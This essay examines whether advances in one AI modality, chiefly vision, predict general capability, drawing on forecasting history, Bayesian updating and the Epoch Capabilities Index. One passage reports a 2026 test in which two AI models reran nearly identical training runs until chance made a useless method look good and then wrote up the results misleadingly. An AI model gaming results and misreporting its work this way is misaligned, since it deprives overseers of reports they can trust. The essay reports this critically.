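# Whether progress in one AI modality predicts progress in general capability

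## What it would mean for one modality to predict the rest

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems work with several kinds of data. Some read and write text, others recognise objects in photographs, generate video or move a robot's arm, and a growing number do several of these things. These abilities improve at different rates. When one improves quickly, as image recognition did in the 2010s, people often take it as a sign that general AI (roughly, a system that can match an educated adult at most mental work) is closer than they had thought. Whether they are right depends on what connects progress in that ability to progress in the others.

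### Terms

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl et al., 2026) defines modalities as the kinds of data that a system can take in or produce, including text, images, video and robotic actions. A domain is a field of tasks, such as mathematics, coding or driving. Modalities and domains do not correspond one-to-one. A student can do geometry from a written description or a diagram, and driving combines video, other sensors and control of the vehicle.

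A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as a label, a prediction or a paragraph. Developers create most current models by training them on examples instead of writing rules by hand. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce its errors on huge numbers of examples. Compute means the chips, software and data centres used for training. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to test different models in the same way. ImageNet, a large collection of images, has served both as training data and as a benchmark.

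General capability is how well one system does across many domains, including ones its developers did not build it for. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, had almost none. It ranks as "Virtuoso Narrow AI", meaning superb at one thing, on a scale that *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) describes. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To score systems against this definition, it divides cognition into ten abilities, including visual processing, and gives each a tenth of the marks. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%.

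Under that scoring scheme, better vision raises the general capability score even if nothing else improves, because vision is part of the total. GPT-5 earned four of the ten available points for visual processing, where GPT-4 had earned none. Full marks for vision, with no other change, would lift GPT-5's total from 57% to 63%. Testing whether vision predicts the rest therefore requires removing the vision points from the total. Some visual ability would still count, since the marks for working memory include remembering images and following long videos.

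*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) points out that psychologists also use "general intelligence" in another sense, to describe correlations between abilities rather than the number of abilities. A system can have many abilities without those abilities being strongly correlated.

### Causing, accompanying and forecasting

"Vision is improving, so general AI is getting closer" can be a causal claim, meaning that if developers made a model better at seeing and changed nothing else, the model would also get better at other things. To test this, researchers would train two models that differ only in their visual training and compare them on tasks without pictures.

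The claim can also be the weaker one that vision and other abilities improve together. Something like this is plainly true of recent models. *Benchmark Correlations*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, not far below the 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category. But such correlations are easy to get. Krakauer notes that early models are bad at everything and late models good at everything, which alone produces high correlations, and that developers train their models on overlapping collections of internet text.

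The forecasting claim requires that advances in vision come first, and that the gap before other abilities follow is steady enough for an observer to use. Vision doesn't have to cause the later advances, just as a falling barometer forecasts rain without causing it. Causation also isn't enough to make vision a useful forecast. If better vision improves a model's mathematics during the same training run, the public learns about both on release day and gets no warning. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* proposes a sensible way to find early signs, by writing out a slow path to AGI and a fast one, then looking for events that would distinguish them. Even an impressive event is a poor indicator if it belongs on both paths.

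### Four routes from vision to everything else

Progress in one modality might predict progress in others if learning transfers between them. A model trained on photographs and text together uses the same weights for both, so what it learns about shape or motion from pictures might help it with a written physics problem. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes an extreme version of this, a "deep" world in which one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and developers can only raise that ability. Early large language models somewhat resembled this. They trained on loosely filtered web text and overtook specialised systems at many language tasks, though this was transfer within text, not from images to text.

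If transfer from vision is strong, a lab that adds visual training and holds everything else fixed should see scores rise on tests without images. Models should also do well on unusual tests that nobody prepared them for. But the effect should be limited to the model that receives the training. A specialist object detector shares no weights with a chatbot, so halving the detector's error rate doesn't improve the chatbot unless someone uses the detector's method or data to build it.

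Vision and other fields may improve together because of a common cause. Bengio and colleagues recount that the transformer, the network design behind most leading models, improved translation, image recognition and speech recognition. They attribute most of the past decade's gains to larger training runs. In *From Words to Worlds* (2025), Li, who built ImageNet, credits the birth of modern AI to that dataset, neural network algorithms and graphics chips, of which only the dataset was specific to vision.

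On this account, fields should advance at about the same time, in both specialist and general models, and should speed up or slow down with compute and methods. Extra effort on vision alone should not affect mathematics. It therefore matters a great deal whether an advance came from something that affects every field, such as cheaper chips, or something that affects only one task, such as a better-labelled set of road signs.

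Investment can also be a common cause. Epoch AI contrasts the deep world with a "contingent" one, where abilities are separate and developers pay to improve each of them because customers want models that do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in either world. Epoch AI does find a small second pattern in the scores: Anthropic's Claude models are better at acting as agents on a computer, and worse at vision and advanced mathematics, than their overall level would suggest. That fits a company that has concentrated on coding, and it is slight evidence against the deep world. Epoch AI acknowledges that the evidence is thin, and the pattern is barely statistically significant. The distinction matters in practice because, in a contingent world, broad progress lasts only while developers can afford to keep improving each ability separately.

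Forecasters have already used the common-cause route. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, an older tool for forecasting advanced AI, took its baseline rate of algorithmic progress from computer vision. That rate was 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, which means that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about 2.5 annually. It is probably too fast for AI in general, which has no test as quick as an image benchmark. Vision researchers can try an idea on a benchmark, see the result and adjust, sometimes to quirks of the benchmark itself.

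General AI may need better vision than current models have. Li argues that language models lack the spatial understanding that people use to park a car or catch a set of keys. In November 2025 Li wrote that leading models handling both images and text rarely beat chance at estimating distance, orientation and size. (Li co-founded World Labs, which builds models of three-dimensional worlds, and so has a stake in the argument.) *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) hypothesizes more generally that a system with a significant weakness in any of ten cognitive faculties, including perception, will fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do.

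If this is right, better vision should change little on text-only tests and a lot on tasks that combine vision with other abilities, such as housework or driving. The change could also be abrupt, because a weak ability may limit a whole task until it passes some threshold. An advance in vision brings general AI closer by more if vision is the last missing ability than if it is one of several. Hendrycks and colleagues gave both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero for storing new long-term memories, and better vision would not have fixed that.

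AI fields compete for chips and people, so an advance in vision could come at the expense of other work. In March 2026, OpenAI decided to close its video app Sora because it wanted to concentrate its staff and computing resources on fewer things, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). CNN's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video app just months after launch* reports that OpenAI spoke of trade-offs on products with high compute costs. A week earlier, an executive had told staff that the company was pausing "side quests" to concentrate on coding and business users, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026).

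If diversion is at work, a lab's progress in other abilities should slow while it spends heavily on images or video, and pick up when it stops. The Sora case doesn't establish this, because the app was also unprofitable and a source of legal trouble, much of its cost presumably came from serving users rather than from research, and OpenAI kept the research team to work on simulating the physical world for robotics. A lab's budget also isn't fixed. An impressive video model may attract enough new money to fund both itself and more work on coding, in which case the money is a common cause of progress in both and video no longer diverts resources from coding.

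All four can operate at once, and some may counteract others. A correlation between vision scores and other scores reflects only their net effect.

### How far an advance should move a forecast

Bayes' rule gives the size of the update. In its odds form it reads:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

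Suppose someone decides what "general" means and which year counts as near, then gives a 30% chance that general AI is near. The odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. Then a striking new vision model appears. If this person would have given such a model an 80% chance of appearing if general AI is near and a 40% chance if it is not, the likelihood ratio is 2. The odds double to about 0.86, a probability of 46%. If the two chances were 88% and 80%, the ratio would be 1.1 and the probability would rise only to 32%. If diversion dominates, so that breakthroughs in vision are somewhat more common when general AI is far off, the ratio falls below 1. A ratio of 0.8 would lower the probability to about 26%.

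Nobody can read these ratios off a chart, and most disagreement about what an advance means comes from different estimates of them. A strong common cause does not guarantee a high ratio. If growing compute would have improved vision whether or not general AI was near, a new vision model can barely change the forecast for general AI even when vision and general capability are tightly correlated across models.

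The extreme case is an advance that everyone expected. Suppose it had a 95% chance of arriving if general AI is near and a 90% chance if it is not. The likelihood ratio is about 1.06, so its arrival raises a 30% probability that general AI is near to 31%. If the advance had not arrived, the ratio would have been 5 to 10, or one half, and the probability would have fallen to about 18%. The small rise is much more likely than the large fall, and the two outcomes, weighted by their chances, average out to the original 30%.

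*Predictable Updating About AI Risk* (Carlsmith, 2023) applies the same logic to the risk of an AI catastrophe. In its example, someone is 80% sure that a coming model will be "scary smart", and would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if it is and 10% if it isn't. Their probability today should therefore be 42%, and it should rise only to 50% if the model turns out as they predicted. A person who sits at 10% beforehand and jumps to 50% afterwards has ignored something they already knew. Carlsmith admits to the same habit. After reading a paper that placed 25 AI agents in a simulated town, Carlsmith felt more inclined to believe that we live in a simulation, although such a paper was entirely to be expected. The arithmetic also implies that nobody should think it more than 50% likely that their probability for a claim will later double. Someone at 30% who feels fairly sure that the next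 few image models will bring them to 60% should be higher than 30% now.

It is also easy to count the same evidence more than once. Multiplying together the results of ten vision benchmarks, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.1, would raise a probability of 30% to about 53%. This is valid only if each result adds new evidence beyond the others. When one new model tops all ten benchmarks, most of the results add little to the first.

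The few past forecasts available can show how well people have judged such advances. Benchmark statistics can show that abilities rise together, but not why. Training experiments can isolate a cause, though often in models much smaller than the strongest ones. Tests of current systems can show whether poor vision limits them today, but not what would happen if it stopped limiting them. Trends over time bear most directly on forecasting because they show which field advanced first, but they are a guide to the future only while whatever drove them continues.

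## How forecasts made after single-domain breakthroughs turned out

Every few years since 2012, AI has had a breakthrough in a single field, and people have revised their views about general AI in response. Few of them recorded a date or probability both before and after, so the older cases are most useful for showing how methods spread from field to field. From 2021 onwards, there are enough recorded forecasts to check.

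### ImageNet and AlphaGo

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a neural network called AlexNet in the yearly ImageNet contest. Programs had five guesses to name the object in each photograph, choosing from 1,000 categories. AlexNet failed on 15.3% of the pictures and the next best team on 26.2%. Neural networks were decades old by then, but AlexNet was large for its time, learned from over a million labelled images, and took less than a week to train on two graphics chips made for video games.

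Most vision researchers, and many in other fields, switched to deep networks (networks with many layers) within a few years. Vision was the most visible success, but speech researchers had begun to train deep networks on graphics chips slightly earlier. Anyone who concluded in 2012 that the method would extend well beyond photographs was right. Predictions about whole jobs were less accurate. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because deep learning would obviously outdo them within five years, or perhaps ten. Networks did become good at spotting particular things in scans, but ten years later hospitals still train radiologists, whose job includes many tasks besides looking at scans.

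Nobody seems to have asked the same people just before and just after AlexNet when they expected general AI, so we cannot tell whether they read too much or too little into the breakthrough.

AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, used the same type of network as AlexNet and processed the Go board much like a small picture. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one. DeepMind had trained it first on records of human games and then by having it play itself. Go suits this kind of training because a program can play as many practice games as needed, and each game has a clear winner. DeepMind soon extended the approach to chess and shogi, which have the same advantage.

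Looking back after ten years, Aaronson (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, calls AlphaGo the "first rumblings" of today's AI. A 2016 survey by the researcher Katja Grace recorded opinion at the time, and Alexander (2023), in *Through a Glass Darkly*, compares it with its 2022 repeat. Grace asked 352 AI researchers when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the median answer was 2061. When the survey asked about every occupation instead, which is nearly the same question, the median was 2138. Answers that shifted by 77 years with the wording are unlikely to have included a careful adjustment for AlphaGo.

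The researchers also forecast dates for 32 specific milestones. By 2023 their 2016 forecasts looked good, with six milestones reached earlier than the median forecast and six later or overdue. The 2022 forecasts were much worse. Nine milestones came earlier than forecast, including eight that the researchers had given less than a 10% chance of happening so soon, and some had already happened when the survey went out. Alexander's explanation is that people pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for how hard a task seems, whatever year it is, and that this worked in 2016 by luck.

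Alexander also found that the order in which the 2022 researchers expected AI to master tasks correlated at only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order. To infer from one ability that another will follow, a forecaster needs some idea of the order in which abilities arrive, and the experts had almost none.

### From language to pictures

The transformer spread from language to images, the opposite direction from AlexNet. Google researchers designed it for translation in 2017, and for the next three years image recognition still mostly used convolutional networks like AlexNet. In 2020 another Google group cut pictures into small square patches and fed them to a nearly standard transformer as if they were words. It did slightly worse than convolutional networks when trained only on ImageNet, but matched or beat them when first trained on about 300 million images.

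Reasoning models work through a problem at length before answering. Their developers first got them working on high-school mathematics and simple code and then found them useful in many other fields, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recounts in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Like AlphaGo's training, theirs rewards results that a computer can check.

Methods cross between fields, and a breakthrough in one field is some evidence of what will soon work in others. But the leading field has changed each time, from vision (with speech) to language to mathematics. A forecaster who watched vision for early signs because of AlexNet would have needed to watch language instead in 2017.

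In April 2022 OpenAI announced DALL-E 2, which turned written descriptions into convincing pictures but was poor at compositionality, or combining the parts as the description specified. Asked for a red sphere on a blue cube with a yellow pyramid to the right, it drew the shapes and colours but mixed up which went where. Scott Alexander expected a few months of research to fix this. A commenter on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, replied that a true solution seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as general AI.

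In June 2022, Alexander bet $100 that by June 2025 the best image model could get three of five odd scenes right, with ten attempts at each. One scene was an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick. DALL-E 2 got none right. Three months later, Alexander counted three successes by Google's Imagen and announced victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He took the result as further evidence that larger models and ordinary progress can sometimes solve very hard problems. Professional data labellers then judged the same pictures and counted only one success. Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* reports that DALL-E 3 got two of the five scenes right in January 2024, and that ChatGPT's 4o model got all five right on 1 June 2025, each on the first try.

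Both men read too much into DALL-E 2's mistakes. Fixing them took nearly three years instead of a few months, and it did not require general AI. Even GPT-5, which came out later in 2025, fell well short of general AI on the scale of Hendrycks and colleagues. In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that the model met the terms of the bet but denies that this settles compositionality in general. He has a point, since Alexander found that 4o still failed on a longer description involving the fox, a basketball, a newspaper and a raven. Alexander's guess that image models mostly needed a better language model looks better than the guess about timing, because the winning model handles text and images together. If that is why it won, progress in language was driving progress in image generation.

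### The week in April 2022

DALL-E 2 also coincided with one of the sharpest recorded changes in forecasts of general AI. Metaculus is a website where people forecast future events and earn points for accuracy. One of its most popular questions is when a single system will be "weakly general", meaning that it can do well on the SAT (an American college entrance exam), interpret ambiguous sentences, play a video game and pass a form of the Turing test. The median date had fluctuated around the 2040s for about a year, but it fell to 2033 within about a week, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022). It had also been at 2033 in 2020, after the release of the language model GPT-3, and had gradually risen again for no obvious reason.

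This cut the expected wait from roughly 20 years to roughly 10. If the chance of arrival were the same every year, a median of 20 years would imply a 29% chance within the next ten, and a median of 10 years would imply 50%. The odds of arrival within ten years rose by a factor of about 2.4, so the week's news would need a likelihood ratio of about 2.4 to justify the change. Alexander doubted that the news justified so large an update, because he had seen four or five equally exciting developments in the previous decade. If five such developments each justified halving the wait, together they would cut it from 20 years to under eight months.

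DALL-E 2's share of the fall is impossible to work out, because the image model appeared within days of PaLM, a very large language model from Google, and Chinchilla, a DeepMind paper and model which suggested that developers could get better results from the same computing power by training differently. Forecasters saw all three at once, and the site recorded one combined date. Separating the effects would have required forecasts from people who had seen DALL-E 2 but not the other two.

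The limited indirect evidence points to PaLM. Alexander reports that most of the Metaculus commenters credited it. One argued that Google could now turn money into better language models almost automatically, and that the results, though predictable, "still remove uncertainty". The question includes two tests of language and none of drawing. A forecaster could have taken DALL-E 2 as a sign of progress in AI generally, but it was not directly relevant to any task the question required.

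Much of the fall may also have had little to do with any of the three. The number of people forecasting on the question rose from 284 to 354 in about a month, and newcomers drawn by exciting news may well expect general AI sooner than the people already there. That alone could lower the median without anyone changing their mind. But even if all 70 newcomers had named earlier dates than everybody else, the median would have moved only to the old group's 38th percentile, treating each forecast as a single date. Whether that shift amounts to ten years depends on how widely the old group disagreed. Metaculus also gives recent forecasts more weight, which would make the effect larger.

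Alexander also raised the possibility of an information cascade, in which people copy one another's views until many forecasts reflect little more than one person's opinion. At the start of that month Eliezer Yudkowsky, an influential writer on AI risk, had published a despairing post that said little new about dates but alarmed a community to which many of the forecasters belonged. Daniel Kokotajlo, then at OpenAI, described a milder effect. He had not worked on the question for about two years, went back to it in April and May because everyone was discussing it, and entered a date based largely on his earlier thinking. In such a case, the news prompts the update but is not the main reason for the new date.

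The wording of the question also mattered, but only from May, when DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could chat, caption images, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. One forecaster's main doubt had been whether anyone would bother to combine language tasks and game playing in one system. Gato removed that doubt, and the forecaster moved the date from 2034 to 2026. The change was sensible given the question's criteria, but it is weak evidence of how close AI was to general capability. Gato's release also cannot explain the fall in April. Metaculus had a second, harder question about general AI, with different tasks, and the dates on the two questions moved roughly together, which suggests that neither question's wording was the main influence.

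AI has advanced so quickly since then that the 2040s now look much too late, and the forecasters were right to move to an earlier date. But they had already predicted 2033 two years earlier. Carlsmith's argument about predictable updating implies that if they had really expected models like PaLM, they should not have moved away from 2033 before those models arrived.

### Four benchmarks and one surprise

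The cleanest test of whether vision gives notice of progress elsewhere comes from a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, set up in August 2021. Steinhardt paid for forecasts of the best score that any AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June of 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025. The forecasters, recruited through a platform called Hypermind, competed for a $5,000 prize pool on each benchmark and gave full probability distributions. Two of the benchmarks concerned vision and two did not. After one year the results were:

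| Benchmark | What it tests | Forecast | Result | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% | +37.6 |
| MMLU | Multiple-choice exams in many subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% | +10.4 |
| Something Something v2 | Recognising actions in short videos | 73.0% | 75.3% | +2.3 |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 | Classifying small images altered to mislead the model | 70.4% | 66.6% | −3.8 |

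Someone who saw only the two vision results would have concluded that AI was progressing at about the expected speed. Over the same period, the best score on MATH rose 43 points from 6.9%, while the forecasters had expected a rise of about 6. They had predicted a score just above 50% for 2025, which Steinhardt thought bold at the time, and models reached that level three years early.

Some of the error came from the forecasters themselves or from the platform. Hypermind's interface limited how much uncertainty they could express on some questions. But Steinhardt also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record that worked without such limits. The 50.3% result was already around the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast for 2026.

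The result also depended heavily on timing. The 50.3% score came from Minerva, a Google model published on the day the forecasts fell due. Had it appeared a day later, the best eligible score would have been about 7%, and the forecasters would have looked too optimistic about mathematics. A single year on four benchmarks is also a small sample, and adversarial CIFAR-10 measures resistance to deliberately misleading images more than general visual ability. The contest is one well-documented case of a very large advance in mathematics with no sign of it in vision, but it does not prove that progress in vision never signals advances in mathematics.

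The forecasters who treated PaLM as the important news of April 2022 were right. Three months later, Minerva, which was PaLM with further training on mathematical text, produced the biggest surprise in the contest.

Some forecasters did better in the second year. Steinhardt (2023) reports in *AI forecasting two years in* that the best MATH score reached 69.6%, at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's own forecast, and that the MMLU result was at the 66th percentile. The Metaculus crowd did about as well as Steinhardt. The MMLU result again fell far outside the range predicted by Hypermind's forecasters. In a separate tournament, generalist forecasters with excellent records initially gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would pass 55% by 2024, apparently because they had not noticed Minerva. AI specialists in the same tournament did better.

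Steinhardt forecast scores on MATH by listing things that might raise them, such as larger models, more mathematical training data and better ways of getting a model to reason in steps, and estimating how much each would add. He missed some causes, but his estimate of the total gain was close. He did not need to form a view about AI in general or examine progress in images.

### Forecasts for 2025

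A later survey tested people who paid close attention to AI. At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people, most of them early in their careers and half of them expecting AI to outperform humans at every task by 2030, forecast where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Epoch AI reviewed the answers. On benchmarks the median forecasts were good:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
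|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine learning problems (1 = human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Repairing real software | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |

The FrontierMath forecast was almost exactly right, but it combined forecasts that were too low with forecasts that were too high. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, a reasoning model that raised the best score from 2% to about 25% within a month or so of the benchmark's release. The median forecast was about 30% below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10% above it afterwards. Epoch AI's reviewer overestimated by more, expecting a score clearly above 50% and considering 75% not unreasonable. Forecasters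 did overreact to o3, but ignoring it would have left them further off. It helped that o3's breakthrough was on the same set of problems they were forecasting.

OSWorld is the only case in the survey where forecasters used models' ability in vision to predict another ability. To use a computer as people do, a model has to look at a screen, and respondents with low forecasts argued that language models were poor at tasks that mix pictures and text. The result beat the median forecast by more than 12 points. Epoch AI points out that a model can do much of OSWorld through text commands, without looking at the screen. Weak vision did limit models, but they could work around it on many of the tasks.

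The same forecasters were less accurate on questions that weren't about benchmarks. They expected the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected public concern about AI to rise about three times as high as it did. Those who thought general AI was near forecast benchmarks no better than those who thought it was further off, so the scores gave neither side much reason to change its mind. Epoch AI notes that a person can expect rapid gains on benchmarks and still think general AI is far off, if they believe benchmarks reveal little about the wider ability to do people's work. It gives the example of Ege Erdil, whose disagreement with other forecasters has since become a disagreement about mathematics.

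### Mathematics in 2026

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, Patel expected AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away.

Progress in mathematics was a major reason. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous problems that each carry a million-dollar award. Patel also had evidence from METR, an independent evaluator that spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was progressing twice as fast on well-defined tasks as a year earlier, probably mostly because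 of the company's own use of AI.

Patel calls even GPT-6 a narrow intelligence, which can solve Millennium problems but cannot do the job of Patel's video editor. The argument connects success in mathematics to general capability through AI research. Both fields offer many well-defined problems with results that a computer can check, so systems that excel at one should soon excel at the other. They would then find the methods that make later systems good at everything else, much as the transformer turned out to be useful far beyond translation. On this view, progress in a domain matters most when the domain is AI research or closely resembles it, and a breakthrough in image generation would matter far less.

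Patel quotes the philosopher Toby Ord on the mathematician's objection that AI proves things but shows very little sign of asking deep questions or opening new fields. Patel accepts this but replies that AI companies do not need deep questions, only changes that make models measurably better. The reply is fair, but it depends on measurement in AI research being as trustworthy as proof in mathematics.

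*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch AI, describes a test that gives reason to doubt that AI can yet do so. Owen and Bye gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of chip time each and asked them to invent a training technique. They compared the results with a recent technique by human researchers that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Sol achieved 15% of the human technique's gain, or 35% on a generous reading that ignores how much its version slowed training, and even this seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

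How the two models failed is more informative than their scores. Both repeated nearly identical training runs, so that chance would eventually make a useless method look good, and then wrote up their results misleadingly. Luck of this kind can easily affect experiments with random variation, but not proof checking. Owen and Bye had to check everything by hand, which removes much of the benefit of using AI for research. Newer models that probably knew the human technique from their training data scored higher but still did not match it.

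Owen and Bye's test was narrow, covering one technique and a handful of models, and they add that recent models score far better than those of a year before. Their result conflicts only with the earliest end of Patel's range, in which AI matches the best researchers within months. It is also compatible with METR's finding, because AI can greatly speed up human researchers before it can replace them. Performance in ordinary office work is uneven as well. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

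Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has seen the same advances in mathematics but draws a weaker conclusion. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026), Erdil puts the chance of a self-sustaining software explosion within three years at 10–20%. In such an explosion, AI would improve AI many times over without additional chips or real-world data. Erdil thinks there is still not enough evidence for this. Kokotajlo, on the other side of the debate, puts the chance above 50%, which makes the odds at least four times Erdil's.

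Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is later than Patel's, but Erdil's estimates have also moved earlier. In a previous interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argued that AGI would take another three decades. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* attributes a similar estimate to Erdil, 30 to 35 years or more until AI greatly speeds up economic growth. A colleague expected 10 to 15 years, and the summary traces their disagreement to how each interpreted AI's uneven progress across abilities. The definitions vary, so the dates are only roughly comparable.

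Uneven progress has already upset one set of expectations. The researchers Grace surveyed in 2016 expected AI to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but not to prove theorems worthy of the top mathematics journals until 2066. AI now solves problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, while Erdil predicts that robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed in 2027.

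## How general capability is measured

Because AI's abilities are uneven, any overall assessment of AI depends on which abilities it includes and how it weights them. Some researchers combine scores from many benchmarks into one index. Others list the abilities a general system should have and score AI systems on each one.

### Many benchmarks, one number

A single benchmark covers a narrow range of ability. Weak models all score near zero on it, and researchers call it saturated once strong models all score near 100%. Epoch AI's data on three mathematics benchmarks show how fast this happens. In 2023 GPT-4 scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1% on a mock exam for entry to the US olympiad. In 2025 GPT-5 scored 87% on the mock exam and 25% on FrontierMath. GSM8K is now too easy to distinguish new models from each other, and FrontierMath is too hard to distinguish old ones.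 But many models have been tested on two of the three benchmarks, and their scores show how much harder one is than the next, so researchers can compare models that never took the same test.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this for 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. A team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind developed the method, which Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. It resembles the statistics that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

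expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α × (C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI value), and D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. α is the benchmark's slope, or how steeply scores rise as capability passes difficulty, and e is a constant, about 2.718. The result is an S-shaped curve called a logistic function. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%.

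For example, ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles on coloured grids, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. GPT-5's capability is 150, which is 4.6 above the difficulty. Multiplying 4.6 by the slope gives 0.97, which the formula converts to an expected score of 72%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024 with a capability of 130, has an expected score of 4%. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has the same difficulty but a slope of only 0.08, so GPT-5's expected score is 59% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's is 23%. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating models close to its difficulty, while WeirdML is useful over a wider range.

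A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together best reproduce all the known scores, and gives a range of uncertainty for each model. It uses no information about release dates or computing power, so a rise in the index over time comes from the scores alone.

Benchmark scores alone don't determine the scale's zero point or units. Adding 10 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI therefore sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 and measures everything else relative to those two. Because the zero point is arbitrary, these numbers don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

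A single index value cannot reproduce a model's score on every benchmark. In an earlier version of the index, three models had values within 0.02 points of each other, at about 138.6. These models' scores on the mock olympiad exam were far apart: Claude Opus 4.1 without its extended reasoning mode got 40%, OpenAI's o3-mini got 64% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash got 73%.

Highly specialised models can get a low ECI because the value has to fit their weak results as well as their strong ones. Qwen2.5-Coder-0.5B, a tiny model built for programming, got 35% on GSM8K, about the same as the general-purpose Llama 2-13B, but its ECI was 84.5 and Llama's was 105.4. The index requires scores on at least four benchmarks, so a model that does only one thing, such as detecting objects in photographs, gets no ECI, and progress in specialist vision models never enters the index directly.

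The index tracks more than its own components. Ho and colleagues compared it with METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons (on a logarithmic scale). Individually, the 18 benchmarks with enough data accounted for a median of 62%. METR's tasks mostly involve software, though, so the comparison doesn't test how well the index reflects vision.

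### How much of the index is visual

Few of the benchmarks used to measure general capability are visual. Ho and colleagues list 39 benchmarks, one more than they say they used, and only three are mainly visual. GeoBench tests whether a model can tell where a photograph was taken, VideoMME tests understanding of videos, and the Visual Physics Comprehension Test covers predicting where a ball in a picture will land. Four others can involve images: OSWorld and OSUniverse, which test the use of a computer with a screen, ScienceQA, and the game benchmark BALROG. The three mainly visual benchmarks make up 8% of the list, and adding the other four brings the share to 18%. Neither figure includes ARC-AGI, because language models usually receive its visual grids as text.

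Suppose a model took all 39 tests and each counted equally. If only its vision improved, by 20 points (the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5), its index value would rise by only about 1.5. The true effect would depend on the slopes and on which tests the model took. Models in the original data had about seven scores each, which could easily include no visual test.

The current set of 59 benchmarks is different, but at least ten of the 13 that Epoch AI runs itself test mathematics, science, factual recall or coding. FrontierMath appears four times, in old and new versions at two difficulty levels. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar ones in effect doubles its weight.

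Because the ECI includes few visual tests, it is a poor measure of vision but fairly good for testing whether vision predicts other capabilities. If a visual benchmark correlates with the ECI, only a small part of that correlation comes from the visual tests in the index.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* describes separate versions of its capabilities index for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity, but none for vision. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall is better at mathematics than its other results suggest. Epoch AI scales each version to rise at the same overall pace as the main index, so these versions cannot show whether mathematics has advanced faster than AI in general. A vision version built the same way would have the same limitation.

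### Scoring a profile of abilities

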